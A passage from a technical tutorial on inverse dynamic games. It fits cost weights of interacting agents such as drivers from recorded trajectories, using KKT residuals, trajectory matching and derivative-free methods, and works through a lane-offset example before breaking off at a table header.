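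$$\Big(\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial u_{i,t}}\Big)^{\!\top}\theta_i+\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_{i,t}}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{i,t+1}=0.$$

The first of these is the state equation, which runs backwards in time from $\lambda_{i,T+1}=0$ because nothing follows the last step. The second is the input equation. The other agents' inputs are fixed in both equations.

In the lane-offset game, the state equations give $\lambda_{i,2}=2q_ix_2$ and $\lambda_{i,1}=2q_i(x_1+x_2)$. Substituting these into the input equations and dividing by 2 gives the open-loop conditions from earlier, written as two residuals for each agent:

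$$u_{i,1}+q_i\,x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_{i,0}+q_i\,(x_1+x_2).$$

### Why the fit is a convex least-squares problem

Once the analyst inserts the recorded states and inputs, every derivative above is a known number. If the cost is linear in the weights, the whole stack of equations for agent $i$ is linear in the remaining unknowns, $\theta_i$ and $\lambda_i$. The fit is then

$$\min_{\theta_i,\lambda_i}\;\big\|C_i\theta_i+D_i\lambda_i\big\|^2,$$

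where the matrices $C_i$ and $D_i$ come from the recording, the features and the dynamics.

This problem is convex because averaging two candidate solutions also averages their violations, and the squared length of an average is never more than the average of the squared lengths. It therefore has no poor local minima, and the result doesn't depend on an initial guess. The features can be arbitrarily nonlinear, since only their values on the recording matter.

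Parameters inside a feature usually destroy this property, but the analyst can sometimes restore it by rewriting the cost. For example, a penalty $a(v-v^*)^2$ on deviation from an unknown desired speed $v^*$ expands into a weighted sum of $v^2$ and $v$ plus a constant, so the analyst can fit the two weights linearly and then calculate $v^*$. A reaction delay can't be rewritten this way.

Agent $i$'s equations contain only its own weights and multipliers, so the analyst can fit each agent separately and in parallel. However, Peters and colleagues point out that separate fits ignore the coupling between the agents' actions. If the recording is inexact, one driver's reaction is evidence about where the other car was, and this method can't use it.

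Each demonstration has its own multipliers, but all demonstrations share the same weights. There are as many state equations as multipliers, so estimating the weights relies on the input equations, one for each recorded input. In the lane-offset game, each agent has two inputs and one unknown weight, which leaves one spare equation that can reveal a wrong model.

### Excluding the zero cost

Without a further condition, the best fit is always $\theta_i=0$ and $\lambda_i=0$. The analyst has to exclude this solution with a normalisation, which also fixes the arbitrary scale of the cost.

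The simplest option is to fix one weight at 1, as with the weight on effort in the lane-offset game. The analyst must choose a feature that the agent cares about, because a true weight of zero cannot be rescaled to 1. Peters and colleagues instead make the weights sum to 1 and keep each above a small positive number. Fixing the length of the weight vector also works, but it makes the set of allowed weights nonconvex.

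A normalisation can still leave other empty costs. Suppose one feature is the distance a car covers along a straight road and another is the sum of its speeds. The two are always proportional, so weights of opposite sign can cancel and leave a cost that doesn't depend on what the driver does. Any recording fits such a cost perfectly. Requiring non-negative weights rules out this case, but doesn't guarantee that the data determine the weights uniquely.

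### The two recordings of the lane-offset game

In the open-loop recording, the offsets are 11, 3 and 1, and each agent steers $-4$ and then $-1$. The residuals are $-1+q_i$ and $-4+4q_i$. Minimising the sum of their squares gives

$$q_i=\frac{1\cdot1+4\cdot4}{1^2+4^2}=\frac{17}{17}=1,$$

and both residuals are zero.

In the feedback recording, the offsets are 31, 9 and 3, and each agent steers $-11$ and then $-3$. The residuals are now $-3+3q_i$ and $-11+12q_i$, so

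$$q_i=\frac{3\cdot3+12\cdot11}{3^2+12^2}=\frac{141}{153}\approx0.92.$$

This is a weighted average of the values the two steps give separately, 1 and 11/12. The first step counts 16 times as much because its offsets are larger. At the fitted weight the residuals are $-4/17$ and $1/17$, and their squares sum to $1/17$. No single weight makes both residuals zero, which suggests that the agents may not have been playing open-loop.

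This warning is weak because the residual is only about 2% of the size of the recorded inputs, and errors of 2% in a real recording would hide it. The number $1/17$ also can't be interpreted by itself, because doubling all the offsets and inputs would quadruple it. The analyst should compare the residual with the size of the inputs, or with the residual under another kind of play.

When the residual can't reach zero, the estimate depends on details of the fit, such as which weight is fixed. If the analyst fixes the weight on the offset at 1 and estimates the weight on effort instead, the ratio between them is 0.9220 rather than 0.9216. This difference is harmless here, but it can be larger when the model fits badly.

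### Exact or approximate multipliers

The calculation above solved the state equations exactly and counted only violations of the input equations, but the general least-squares problem also allows violations of the state equations. For the feedback recording, treating the two multipliers as free unknowns gives $q_i=74/81$, or about 0.914, which is lower than the value from either step alone. The two versions agree only when the recording is an exact equilibrium of the assumed kind.

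*Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control* (Molloy, Inga and colleagues, 2020) developed both versions for continuous time, where the multipliers are functions of time and the state equations are differential equations. The soft-constrained method minimises the violations of both sets of conditions, with a factor that sets how much the state equations count. The hard-constrained method requires the state equations to hold exactly. Since these equations are linear, the multipliers equal a matrix times the weights. The analyst computes this matrix by integrating backwards from the end of the recording, which leaves only the weights unknown.

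Molloy and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated game modelled on birds avoiding mid-air collisions. Two agents move in three dimensions, so the game has 12 states, and each agent's cost has seven features. With one weight fixed, the soft version has 18 unknowns per agent and the hard version has six. Given the exact trajectories, the soft version recovered all the weights with errors below 0.05%, and the hard version with errors below 0.17%. They attribute these errors to the numerical tolerance of the differential-equation solver. The hard version needed the input equations at only three instants, although it still used the whole trajectory to compute the multipliers.

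These tests check the algebra using perfect data from the assumed model. The researchers describe noisy trajectories and wrong features as open problems. The tests do establish that the method needs little computation, since each agent requires only one differential equation and some linear algebra.

### Limits on inputs and states

A driver who is already braking as hard as possible might want to brake harder. The equations so far don't include this limit, and a fit that ignores it will wrongly attribute its effect to the driver's preferences.

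Suppose the driver in the lane-offset game can correct at most 2 units per step, while the assistant has no limit. Both true weights are 1. From an offset of 9, the driver steers $-2$ and then $-1$, and the assistant steers $-4$ and then $-1$. The car moves to 3 and then to 1. If the analyst ignores the limit, the driver's residuals are $-1+q_1$ and $-2+4q_1$, and the fitted weight is $9/17$, just over half the true value.

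To include a limit, write it as $h(x_t,u_t)\le0$ and give it a multiplier $\nu_{i,t}\ge0$, which adds a term to the agent's stationarity equations. The KKT conditions also require complementarity:

$$\nu_{i,t}\,h(x_t,u_t)=0.$$

This condition is hard to handle in the forward game because the solver must find out which limits the agents will reach. In the inverse problem, the recording already shows which limits they reached. The analyst sets the multiplier to zero where the agent stayed inside a limit and treats it as an additional non-negative unknown where the agent reached the limit. The fit is still a convex problem.

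In the example, the driver reaches the limit at the first step only. If $m$ is half the new multiplier, the first residual becomes $-2+4q_1-m$. The second step gives $q_1=1$, so the first residual is zero when $m=2$. The first step alone shows only that $q_1$ is at least $1/2$, because $m$ can't be negative. In general, an action at the limit gives only a lower bound on how much the agent wanted to go further. A recording full of emergency braking may therefore contain less information about a driver's weights than an uneventful one.

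Real recordings never touch a limit exactly, so the analyst needs a tolerance to decide when a driver has reached it. The analyst can instead keep the complementarity condition as another residual, equal to the recorded distance from the limit times the multiplier. This residual is also linear in the unknowns.

In 2020, Awasthi and Lamperski extended the residual method of Rothfuß and colleagues to problems with limits on states and inputs. *Forward and Inverse Methods in Optimal Control and Dynamic Game Theory* (Awasthi, 2019) had already shown that the constrained problem still splits into one inverse optimal control problem per agent. The hard-constrained method of Molloy and colleagues handles input limits more simply, by leaving out the input equations whenever the agent is at a limit. In the example, this drops the first step and gives $q_1=1$ from the second. The method doesn't cover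 limits on the state, such as a minimum distance between cars, because their multipliers enter the state equations and so affect all earlier steps.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the limits. If the minimum distance that drivers keep is unknown, the recording doesn't show when they reached it, so at every step the analyst has to consider both that they had reached it and that they had not. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) handles these either-or choices by writing each agent's KKT conditions as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These programs can recover constraints that depend on several agents, such as collision avoidance, but they are not convex and can become much harder to solve as the number of choices grows.

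### Fitting feedback play

The equilibrium conditions for feedback play are nested, so each agent's conditions contain the unknown slopes of the other agents' policies. Solving for all the unknowns at once would multiply some of them together, making the fitting problem non-convex.

The usual remedy is to estimate the rules first, by fitting each agent's inputs as a function of the state, and then treat the fitted rules as known. This makes the equilibrium conditions linear again in each agent's own weights.

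For the feedback recording of the lane-offset game, assume that each agent's rule is to steer by some multiple of the offset. At the second step, each agent steered $-3$ from an offset of 9, so both rules are to steer $-x_1/3$. Under these rules, agent $i$'s cost from $x_1$ onwards is

$$q_ix_1^2+q_i\left(\tfrac{x_1}{3}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{x_1}{3}\right)^2=\frac{10q_i+1}{9}\,x_1^2,$$

which is linear in $q_i$. The first-step residual is therefore $u_{i,0}+\frac{10q_i+1}{9}x_1$. With the recorded values this is $-11+(10q_i+1)$, which is zero at $q_i=1$. The second-step residual, $-3+3q_i$, is also zero there.

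Applying both sets of conditions to both recordings gives the following, for either agent:

| Recording | Conditions | Weight from first step | Weight from second step | Fitted weight | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Open-loop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open-loop | Feedback | 11/10 | 1 | 119/109 | 1/109 |
| Feedback | Open-loop | 11/12 | 1 | 141/153 | 1/17 |
| Feedback | Feedback | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

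With clean data, comparing the residuals of the two fitted models identifies the kind of play, but only because there are more equations than weights.

In continuous time, the conditions for feedback play are the coupled Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations. Karg, Varga and Hohmann (2024), in *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games*, use them for nonlinear games with no end time. Each agent's rule $\mu_i(x)$ and cost-to-go $V_i(x)$ must satisfy

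$$0=\nabla V_i\cdot\Big(f+\sum_jG_j\mu_j\Big)+Q_i+\sum_j\mu_j^\top R_{ij}\mu_j$$

at every state $x$. Here $Q_i$ is the agent's cost on the state, the matrices $R_{ij}$ are its costs on the inputs, $f$ is the motion without inputs, and $G_j$ is the effect of agent $j$'s input. Karg and colleagues write $V_i$ and $Q_i$ as weighted sums of known functions. They first fit the rules to the recording by least squares, then insert them into the equation, which becomes linear in the remaining weights. Each step is a convex problem for each agent. The first step normally also determines part of $V_i$, and this excludes the zero cost without a separate normalisation.

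The test game has two agents, two states and one input per agent, with five weights in each agent's cost. The computation took 2.22 seconds. Some recovered weights differed from the true ones. The first agent's weight on one squared state came out at about 1 instead of 2, and a weight of about 0.5 appeared on a product of the two states, which the true cost doesn't contain. The resulting trajectories still matched the recording almost exactly, because several costs lead to the same rules.

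Karg and colleagues then tested what happens when the analyst chooses the wrong functions. With the correct functions, the sum of all errors in the states, scaled by the largest recorded values, was 0.01. When the first agent's true cost-to-go contained a term that the model lacked, the sum rose to 453, but the error in the fitted rules stayed within a bound. When they instead added a false term, $\tfrac15x_1^4$, where $x_1$ is the first state, to the first agent's cost in the model, the sum was 1,811. Two of the first agent's weights turned negative, and the predicted trajectories no longer resembled the recorded ones. The fitted rules were still exactly right, so an analyst who had stopped after the first step would have had a good description of the behaviour.

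This failure is probably worse than a typical one. In the basic test, the researchers evaluated the equation on a grid of states extending to 10 in each direction, although the recordings started within 3 of the origin. If they used the same grid here, then at its edge the false term was ten times as large as the agent's true cost on $x_1$. Testing the equation at states that nobody visited is convenient, but it requires the rules and the features to be correct there too.

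### Linear-quadratic games and random disturbances

In linear-quadratic games, the cost-to-go is a quadratic function of the state, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations reduce to coupled Riccati equations for its coefficients. Martirosyan and Cao (2023), in *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games*, estimate the rules by least squares for games with no end time. They then choose arbitrary costs on the inputs, adjust each agent's cost-to-go by gradient descent until it implies the estimated rule, and compute the costs on the state from the Riccati equations. This gives one of infinitely many games with the same equilibrium rules as the recorded one. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, in *Solution Sets for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, describe how to find all of them. Martirosyan and Cao also have a version that doesn't require knowing the dynamics.

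*Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, from December 2025, covers games that end and have random disturbances to the state. In this class of games, the disturbances don't change the equilibrium rules, so the analyst can estimate the costs as if there were none. The rules vary over time. At each instant, the method fits them by least squares across the demonstrations and inserts them into the Riccati equations, which gives equations linear in the weights. It then estimates the strength of the disturbances from the movement that the dynamics and inputs don't explain. In the lane-offset game, a gust that pushes the car from 3 to 6 would appear as 3 units of unexplained movement.

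The researchers ran the simulated test ten times, with two agents, two states and 20 demonstrations of 500 time steps each. When they used the equations at only 20 of the 500 steps, the largest error averaged 0.2% for the mean state and 6% for the mean inputs, and the computation took 1.4 seconds. Using all 500 steps reduced both errors to below 0.01% but took 16.8 seconds. The variances of the states and inputs were harder to reproduce. Their errors fell from 11–14% to 1–2% at 100 steps and hardly changed after that. The researchers suggest that reducing them further would take more demonstrations.

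This method needs demonstrations that differ enough at each instant to reveal the slope of every rule, which takes at least as many demonstrations as there are state variables. In the test, all 20 demonstrations started from the same state, and only the disturbances made them differ. To determine the weights up to scale, the method also needs each agent to have as many independent inputs as the game has state variables. A driver who controls only a car's acceleration doesn't meet this condition in a game whose state includes the car's position and speed, and the two people steering one machine usually won't either.

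### What the recording must contain

Residual methods need every state and every agent's inputs, because the derivatives in the equations depend on them. If the recording contains only positions, the analyst has to differentiate them once for speeds and again for accelerations, which amplifies measurement errors and can bias the weights. The methods also need the dynamics to be known (apart from the exception above), and both the costs and the dynamics to be differentiable. A penalty that suddenly switches on below a certain distance has no derivative at that distance, and the same problem arises in the dynamics of robots that make and break contact with objects.

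An open-loop recording must also cover the interaction up to its end, because the method sets the multipliers to zero after the last step. Suppose the analyst has only the first step of the open-loop lane-offset recording, from 11 to 3, and assumes that the game ended there. The condition is then $q_ix_1=-u_{i,0}$, which gives $q_i=4/3$. The agents were steering partly because of the second step, but the analyst attributes all of that effort to the first.

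Peters and colleagues found a severe case of this in a simulation of two vehicles with crossing paths. One vehicle turned left early to avoid the other later. Given noisy observations of the first 10 of 25 time steps, the residual method could fit the turn only with an extremely large penalty on proximity, and it predicted that the vehicles would quickly drive away from each other. An analyst can avoid the false assumption by leaving the final multipliers free, but this removes equations. In the one-step lane recording it removes all of them, so any weight would fit.

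The agents must also have been close to an equilibrium. If they weren't, the residual is large for all weights and doesn't measure how likely their behaviour was. The maximum-entropy variant by Inga and colleagues uses a probability model to measure this likelihood.

### Fits that are not equilibria

The KKT conditions are only a local test, so the recorded agents need not have found the best possible plans. But the residual can also be zero at a plan that is locally the worst.

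The one-step lane-offset game has a simple example. Starting from an offset of 3, both agents steer $-2$, and the car overshoots to $-1$. The residual for each agent is $u_i+q_ix_1=-2-q_i$, and the fit gives $q_i=-2$ with no residual at all. Under this cost, each agent wants to be far from the centre of the lane. With the other agent's $-2$ fixed, agent $i$ pays

$$-2\,(1+u_i)^2+u_i^2=-u_i^2-4u_i-2,$$

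which is highest at $u_i=-2$. The recorded input is the worst one available, and any other would have cost the agent less.

If the analyst requires $q_i\ge0$, the best fit is $q_i=0$ with a residual of $-2$, which is as large as the input. The large residual correctly shows that the model can't explain the overshoot. Requiring non-negative weights is a sufficient safeguard in this game because it makes each agent's cost convex in its own inputs, but it isn't sufficient in most driving games because their proximity features are not convex.

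After the fit, the analyst can test the curvature of each agent's problem at the recorded plan, for instance with the eigenvalue count that Zhang and Tsiotras use in their solver. It is also worth solving the forward game once with the fitted weights and comparing the result with the recording. Peters and colleagues note that some weights affect the trajectory much more than others, while the residual method minimises the violation without regard to the resulting trajectory. Weights with a small residual can therefore still produce a path quite different from the recording.

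## Fitting costs by matching the game's predicted trajectory

An analyst can compare the recording with the trajectory that the game produces under trial weights, and adjust the weights until the two are as close as possible. This usually takes more computation than the residual method, which measures how far the recording violates the equilibrium conditions. But the analyst does not need to observe the agents' inputs or every state, and the resulting weights have an equilibrium that resembles what the agents did.

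### The bilevel problem

Let $y$ be the observations, which may be noisy and may lack some states, all the inputs and whole stretches of time. A measurement model $p(y\mid x,u)$ gives the likelihood of these observations if the true trajectory was $(x,u)$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\theta,\,x_0,\,x,\,u}\;p(y\mid x,u)\quad\text{subject to }(x,u)\text{ being an equilibrium for weights }\theta\text{ and initial state }x_0.$$

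The outer problem chooses the weights and the initial state, and the inner problem is the game. The initial state has to be estimated because the first camera frame is as noisy as any other, and an error in the initial state would shift the whole predicted path.

With Gaussian noise, maximising the likelihood means minimising

$$\sum_{t\in\mathcal O}\big(y_t-h(x_t)\big)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\big(y_t-h(x_t)\big),$$

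where $\mathcal O$ is the set of observed steps, $h$ picks out the measured quantities (positions but not speeds, for example), and the noise covariance $\Sigma_t$ makes precise measurements count for more. If there are several demonstrations, each has its own trajectory and initial state, and all of them share the weights. The analyst still has to exclude the zero cost with a normalisation.

Take the two-step lane-offset game with open-loop play. Suppose the analyst knows that the car started at an offset of 11 and ended at 1, but has no inputs and no middle offset. The residual method can't even start with this recording. If the analyst assumes that both agents have the same weight $q$, the equilibrium conditions give

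$$x_2=\frac{11}{1+6q+4q^2},\qquad x_1=(1+2q)\,x_2.$$

Setting $x_2=1$ gives $q=1$, and the model then gives the missing offset, 3, and all four inputs. The estimate of $q$ depends on assuming that the two weights are equal, because the offsets alone determine only their sum.

### Equilibrium conditions as constraints

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, replaced the requirement of an equilibrium with the stacked KKT conditions of all agents. If $G$ stands for these conditions, the problem becomes

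$$\min_{\theta,x,u,\lambda}\;\sum_{t\in\mathcal O}\big(y_t-h(x_t)\big)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\big(y_t-h(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(x,u,\lambda;\theta)=0.$$

A general-purpose solver such as IPOPT adjusts the weights, trajectory and multipliers together, without solving the game for any trial set of weights. Only the final trajectory has to satisfy the conditions, so the intermediate ones may not be equilibria for any weights.

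The residual method uses the same equations $G$, but it fixes the trajectory at the recorded values and allows errors in the equations. With KKT constraints, the equations hold exactly and the estimated trajectory can differ from the recording. The two methods agree when the recording is complete, free of error and consistent with the model. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on where the errors come from. KKT constraints treat every mismatch as measurement error, so even if the camera is accurate and the driver is careless, the fit treats the driver's behaviour as part of an exact equilibrium. In simulations by Peters and colleagues, KKT constraints recovered the weights more accurately than residuals did, but the only errors were sensor noise, which favours KKT constraints.

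The constraints can also extend past the last observation, so an analyst can fit an interaction that is still going on. Suppose the recording has only the first step of the lane-offset game, from 11 to 3. The residual fit that treated the game as over there gave a weight of $4/3$. If the analyst knows that a second step follows, setting $x_1=3$ in the formulas above gives $3q^2-q-2=0$, and the positive solution is the correct weight, $q=1$. Likewise, in the simulation of two vehicles with crossing paths, a modest proximity penalty was enough to explain the early left turn once the model included the later steps. For traffic with no natural end, Peters and colleagues fit a moving window of fixed length, so the problem doesn't grow over time. In their highway example, the window covers the last 5 seconds of observations and the next 10 seconds of predictions.

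The program is large because the trajectory and the multipliers are unknowns as well as the weights. Two cars with four states and two inputs each, five weights per car and 25 time steps give about 700 unknowns, only ten of which are weights. Five such cars give about 3,200. Most of these are multipliers, since each agent has one for every state in the game at every step. If each agent controls only its own car, the multipliers on the other cars' motion don't affect its choices, so the analyst can leave them out.

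The constraints are still only first-order conditions, so this fit needs the same safeguards as a residual fit. In the example with offsets of 11 and 1, a weight of $-5/2$ also satisfies the constraints, and the car goes from 11 to $-4$ and then to 1.

Limits on inputs and states are a bigger obstacle. In a residual fit, the recording shows when a driver reached a limit. Here the trajectory is unknown, so the solver must also determine whether the driver was at the limit or the limit's multiplier was zero. Solvers for smooth problems handle these either-or conditions poorly, and Peters and colleagues' method leaves out inequality constraints.

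### Differentiating the equilibrium

The analyst can instead keep the game solver as a separate step and calculate how its solution changes with the weights. Stack the states, inputs and multipliers of the game into one vector $z$, and write the equilibrium conditions as $F(z,\theta)=0$. The solution $z^*(\theta)$ satisfies this equation for all weights near the current ones, so the total derivative of $F$ is zero:

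$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\frac{dz^*}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{dz^*}{d\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}.$$

This step uses the implicit function theorem, which requires $\partial F/\partial z$ to be invertible. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the mismatch with respect to the weights. A Newton-type solver already builds $\partial F/\partial z$ to solve the game, so the derivative takes little extra computation.

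In the lane-offset game with a common weight, eliminating the inputs leaves two conditions:

$$x_1-11+2q(x_1+x_2)=0,\qquad x_2-x_1+2q\,x_2=0.$$

Differentiating both with respect to $q$ at $q=1$, where the offsets are 3 and 1, gives

$$3x_1'+2x_2'=-8,\qquad -x_1'+3x_2'=-2.$$

The solution is $x_1'=-20/11$ and $x_2'=-14/11$, so raising the weight by 0.1 lowers the final offset by about 0.13.

Suppose the analyst starts fitting the weight from $q=1/2$. The game then ends at an offset of 2.2 instead of the recorded 1, and the derivative of the final offset with respect to $q$ is $-4.4$. If the offset were linear in $q$, raising $q$ by $1.2/4.4$ would remove the error. This step raises $q$ to 0.77, and repeating the calculation raises it to 0.95 and then to 0.998.

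Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, extended this approach to games with limits and collision constraints by writing the game as a mixed complementarity problem. In such a problem, each unknown $z_j$ has a lower bound $a_j$, an upper bound $b_j$ and a matching function $F_j$, and a solution satisfies one of the following for every $j$:

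$$z_j=a_j,\;F_j\ge0;\qquad a_j<z_j<b_j,\;F_j=0;\qquad z_j=b_j,\;F_j\le0.$$

States and inputs have no bounds, so their stationarity equations must hold exactly. The multiplier on a limit has a lower bound of zero and is paired with the distance from the limit. Either the multiplier is zero and the agent is within the limit, or the multiplier is positive and the distance is zero.

If an unknown is at its bound and its function is nonzero, it stays there when the weights change slightly, so its derivative is zero. Liu and colleagues drop these unknowns and apply the formula above to the rest. If an unknown is at its bound and its function is zero, the solution has a kink, so they use a one-sided derivative. If the matrix is not invertible, they use a least-squares solution. Neither case came up in 100 simulations of a game in which one robot tracks another.

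Liu and colleagues give all agents the same multiplier for a constraint they share, such as a minimum distance between cars. This assumes that the agents take equal responsibility for keeping apart. If one driver leaves the avoiding to others, the method can fit that behavior only by adjusting its estimates of that driver's other preferences.

In a simulated ramp merge, Liu and colleagues estimated each driver's preferred speed and lane, and compared their method with one whose KKT constraints left out the inequalities. With three cars, the two methods predicted trajectories about equally well, with mean errors of 1.29 m and 1.32 m. The error in the estimated preferences was 0.41 with the inequalities and 2.39 without them. The reason is probably the same as in the example of the driver with limited steering.

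### Feedback games

KKT constraints are much harder to use for feedback play, because the equilibrium conditions are nested. Li and colleagues instead solve the forward game with iLQGames, which returns a trajectory and a linear-quadratic approximation of the game around that trajectory. The approximation has linear dynamics and a quadratic version of every cost feature.

Changing a weight directly affects the equilibrium of this linear-quadratic game. It also moves the trajectory around which the solver made its approximations. Differentiating this second effect takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues ignore it. They treat the linear dynamics and the quadratic features as constants, and differentiate only the solution of the linear-quadratic game with respect to the weights on those features. They find the derivative with respect to the initial state in the same way.

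The lane-offset game is already linear-quadratic, so this shortcut gives the exact derivative. With a common weight $q$, the feedback equilibrium satisfies

$$x_1=\frac{x_0}{1+2c},\qquad c=q+\frac{q+q^2}{(1+2q)^2},$$

where $c\,x_1^2$ is each agent's cost from $x_1$ onwards. At $q=1$, $c$ is $11/9$ and its derivative is $28/27$. From a starting offset of 31, the derivative of $x_1$ is therefore $-168/31$, or about $-5.4$. This includes the change in the rule that each agent expects the other to follow at the second step. For a turning car the shortcut is only approximate, because the sideways movement produced by a given speed depends on the car's heading, and the frozen model keeps the old heading.

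Each round of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Solve the game for the current weights and initial state.
2. Move the initial state a step down the approximate gradient. A line search tries different step lengths until the mismatch falls enough.
3. Solve the game again from the new initial state.
4. Move the weights a step down their approximate gradient, again with a line search.

The algorithm stops when the weights barely change. If it reaches its iteration limit first, it returns the best weights it found. It solves the game at least twice in each round, plus additional times for the step lengths that the line searches try. Li and colleagues report no run times.

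In the two-car tests, the mismatch fell steadily on average, even with incomplete recordings. This is good evidence that the approximate gradient usually gives a direction that reduces the mismatch. It is weaker evidence of the gradient's accuracy, because the line search accepts only steps that reduce the mismatch.

### Searching without derivatives

A search without derivatives treats the game solver as a black box. It works with any kind of equilibrium, and with parameters that have no derivative, such as a reaction delay counted in whole video frames. But it has to solve the game many times. Trying every combination of ten values for each of four weights would take 10,000 solutions.

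LUCIDGames, the method by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, reduces this number with an unscented Kalman filter. The filter represents the current belief about the weights as a Gaussian distribution and picks a small set of sample points with the same mean and spread. It solves the game at each point, compares the predictions with the next observation, and updates the mean and spread. The standard version uses $2d+1$ points for $d$ unknown weights, so ten weights need 21 game solutions per update. The solutions are independent, so they can be computed in parallel.

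In the lane-offset game from 11, suppose the sample points for the common weight are 0, $1/2$ and 1. The predicted final offsets are 11, 2.2 and 1, decreasing as the weight increases. The observed offset of 1 is below the average prediction, so the filter raises its estimate of the weight.

Peters and colleagues point out that LUCIDGames relies on exact observations of the state to limit how many games it has to solve. If the state is also uncertain, the filter needs sample points for it as well. Liu and colleagues note that the filter is also limited by its assumption that the belief has a single peak. At a junction, some sample points may lead to an equilibrium in which the first car goes ahead, and others to one in which it waits. The average prediction then has both cars crossing at about the same time, although they don't do this in any equilibrium.

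Bayesian optimisation suits problems with few unknowns and a slow solver. It fits a statistical model to the mismatches found so far, then tries weights where the predicted mismatch is small or very uncertain. The number of trials it needs tends to grow quickly with the number of weights, so it is more practical for tuning one or two parameters, such as a reaction delay, than for fitting a complete cost function for every driver.

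### Where the non-convexity comes from

The residual problem is convex when costs are linear in the weights, but matching trajectories is generally not, even for linear-quadratic games. The one-step lane-offset game shows why. Each agent's condition is

$$u_i+q_i\,x_1=0.$$

If the analyst takes $x_1$ from the recording, this condition is linear in the weight. If $x_1$ is also unknown, the equation multiplies two unknowns. Suppose the driver steered $-3$. The condition holds for a final offset of 1 and a weight of 3, and also for a final offset of 3 and a weight of 1. Their average, an offset of 2 and a weight of 2, would require the driver to steer $-4$. The set of solutions is therefore curved, and the average of two solutions need not be a solution.

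Eliminating the trajectory leaves the fitting problem nonconvex. In the two-step game with a recorded final offset of 1, the squared mismatch is 0 at $q=1$, 0.64 at $q=3$ and 0.84 at $q=5$. If the mismatch were convex in $q$, its value at $q=3$ could be at most the average of its values at $q=1$ and $q=5$, which is 0.42.

This particular curve has only one minimum for non-negative weights, so descent can still find it, but the slope changes from $-1320$ at $q=0$ to about 0.009 at $q=10$. No fixed step length works at both ends. Once a weight is so large that the agents bring the car almost to the centre, increasing it further hardly changes the trajectory.

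The gradient can also be zero at a wrong answer. Suppose the car in the one-step game starts at an offset of 10, the driver can correct at most 4, and the assistant's weight is 1. The driver's true weight is $1/2$, so the driver steers $-2$, the assistant steers $-4$, and the car ends at 4. If the analyst first guesses a driver's weight of 2, the predicted driver steers the maximum, $-4$, and the car ends at 3. Any driver's weight above $4/3$ gives the same result, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent stays at 2.

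Interaction terms can cause the same trouble. The tracking game of Liu and colleagues has a penalty proportional to

$$\max(0,\,d_{\min}-d)^3,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the robots. If the predicted robots stay further apart than $d_{\min}$, small changes to the weight on this term have no effect, even if the recorded robots came much closer. Peters and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the squared distance, which still has some effect when the cars are far apart. That makes fitting easier, but it also assumes that drivers respond to cars at any distance.

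Several equilibria for the same cost are harder to deal with. Suppose the recording shows the first car crossing a junction at 2 seconds and the second at 4 seconds. Even with the correct weights, the solver might return the equilibrium in which they cross in the opposite order. The mismatch is then large, so descent will change the correct weights, perhaps by giving the second driver an unusually strong preference for driving slowly. At some point the solver may switch to the other order, making the mismatch jump. The derivative can't predict this jump because it describes only small changes to the current equilibrium.

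KKT constraints have an advantage when a game has several equilibria, because the trajectory is an unknown and the outer problem can choose the equilibrium that fits best. A method that substitutes the solver's output into the likelihood uses whichever equilibrium the solver finds. Li and colleagues note that a minimum of this substituted problem is in general only a local solution of the original problem, but is global when the equilibrium is unique. Starting the inner solver from the recorded trajectory can reduce the risk of finding an equilibrium that fits poorly.

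### What the remedies guarantee

The easiest remedy is to start the solver from a good initial guess. Peters and colleagues first ignore the costs and find the most likely trajectory that obeys the dynamics, then start their solver from it. The analyst can also run the residual method on this smoothed trajectory to get starting values for the weights and multipliers. If the recording is exact and complete and the model is right, these values already solve the problem. With noisy data, they can be a bad starting point. In one set of simulations with fully observed but noisy states, 104 of 880 residual fits produced weights for which the researchers could not solve the forward game.

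Fitting from several sets of starting weights and keeping the best result never gives a worse fit than using just one of them. But no fixed number of starts guarantees finding the global minimum, and agreement between the results is weak evidence of it if the starting weights were close together. At a junction, it also helps to start the inner solver once with each car going first. Otherwise, the solver may return the same wrong order for many sets of weights.

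Regularisation adds a small penalty on large weights, such as $\mu\|\theta\|^2$. Li and colleagues used this with $\mu=10^{-4}$ in a three-car test with a non-convex cost, where the open-loop baseline had numerical problems. The penalty stops weights from growing without limit when the data barely constrain them. It can also break ties between costs that fit equally well, but the cost it selects may not be the true one. If the analyst drops the assumption of a common weight in the lane-offset game, the offsets determine only the sum, $q_1+q_2=2$. A very small penalty then gives 1 and 1, which is correct, but it would give the same answer if the true weights were 2 and 0.

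During an ongoing interaction, each new fit can start from the previous one. This warm start saves time and makes the solver more likely to stay with the same equilibrium, which helps as long as the drivers stay with it too. If the car that seemed to be waiting goes first instead, a warm start can keep the model on the old order for too long, so the analyst should occasionally also try a fit from scratch.

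Liu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to estimate the other drivers' preferences from recent observations, by passing the gradient of the mismatch back through the game solver. In their seven-car merge, starting from this estimate cut computation time by more than 60%, with a slight loss in performance. The network must have been trained on similar situations, so it is a useful supplement to a warm start, but the fit still needs to be checked.

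### Computation with more agents and longer horizons

Liu and colleagues timed their method on the ramp merge with a horizon of ten steps. The table's second column shows the time for a planner that guesses the other drivers' preferences and solves the game without fitting.

| Cars | Game solution only | Fit by differentiating the game | Average number of updates | Fit with KKT constraints |
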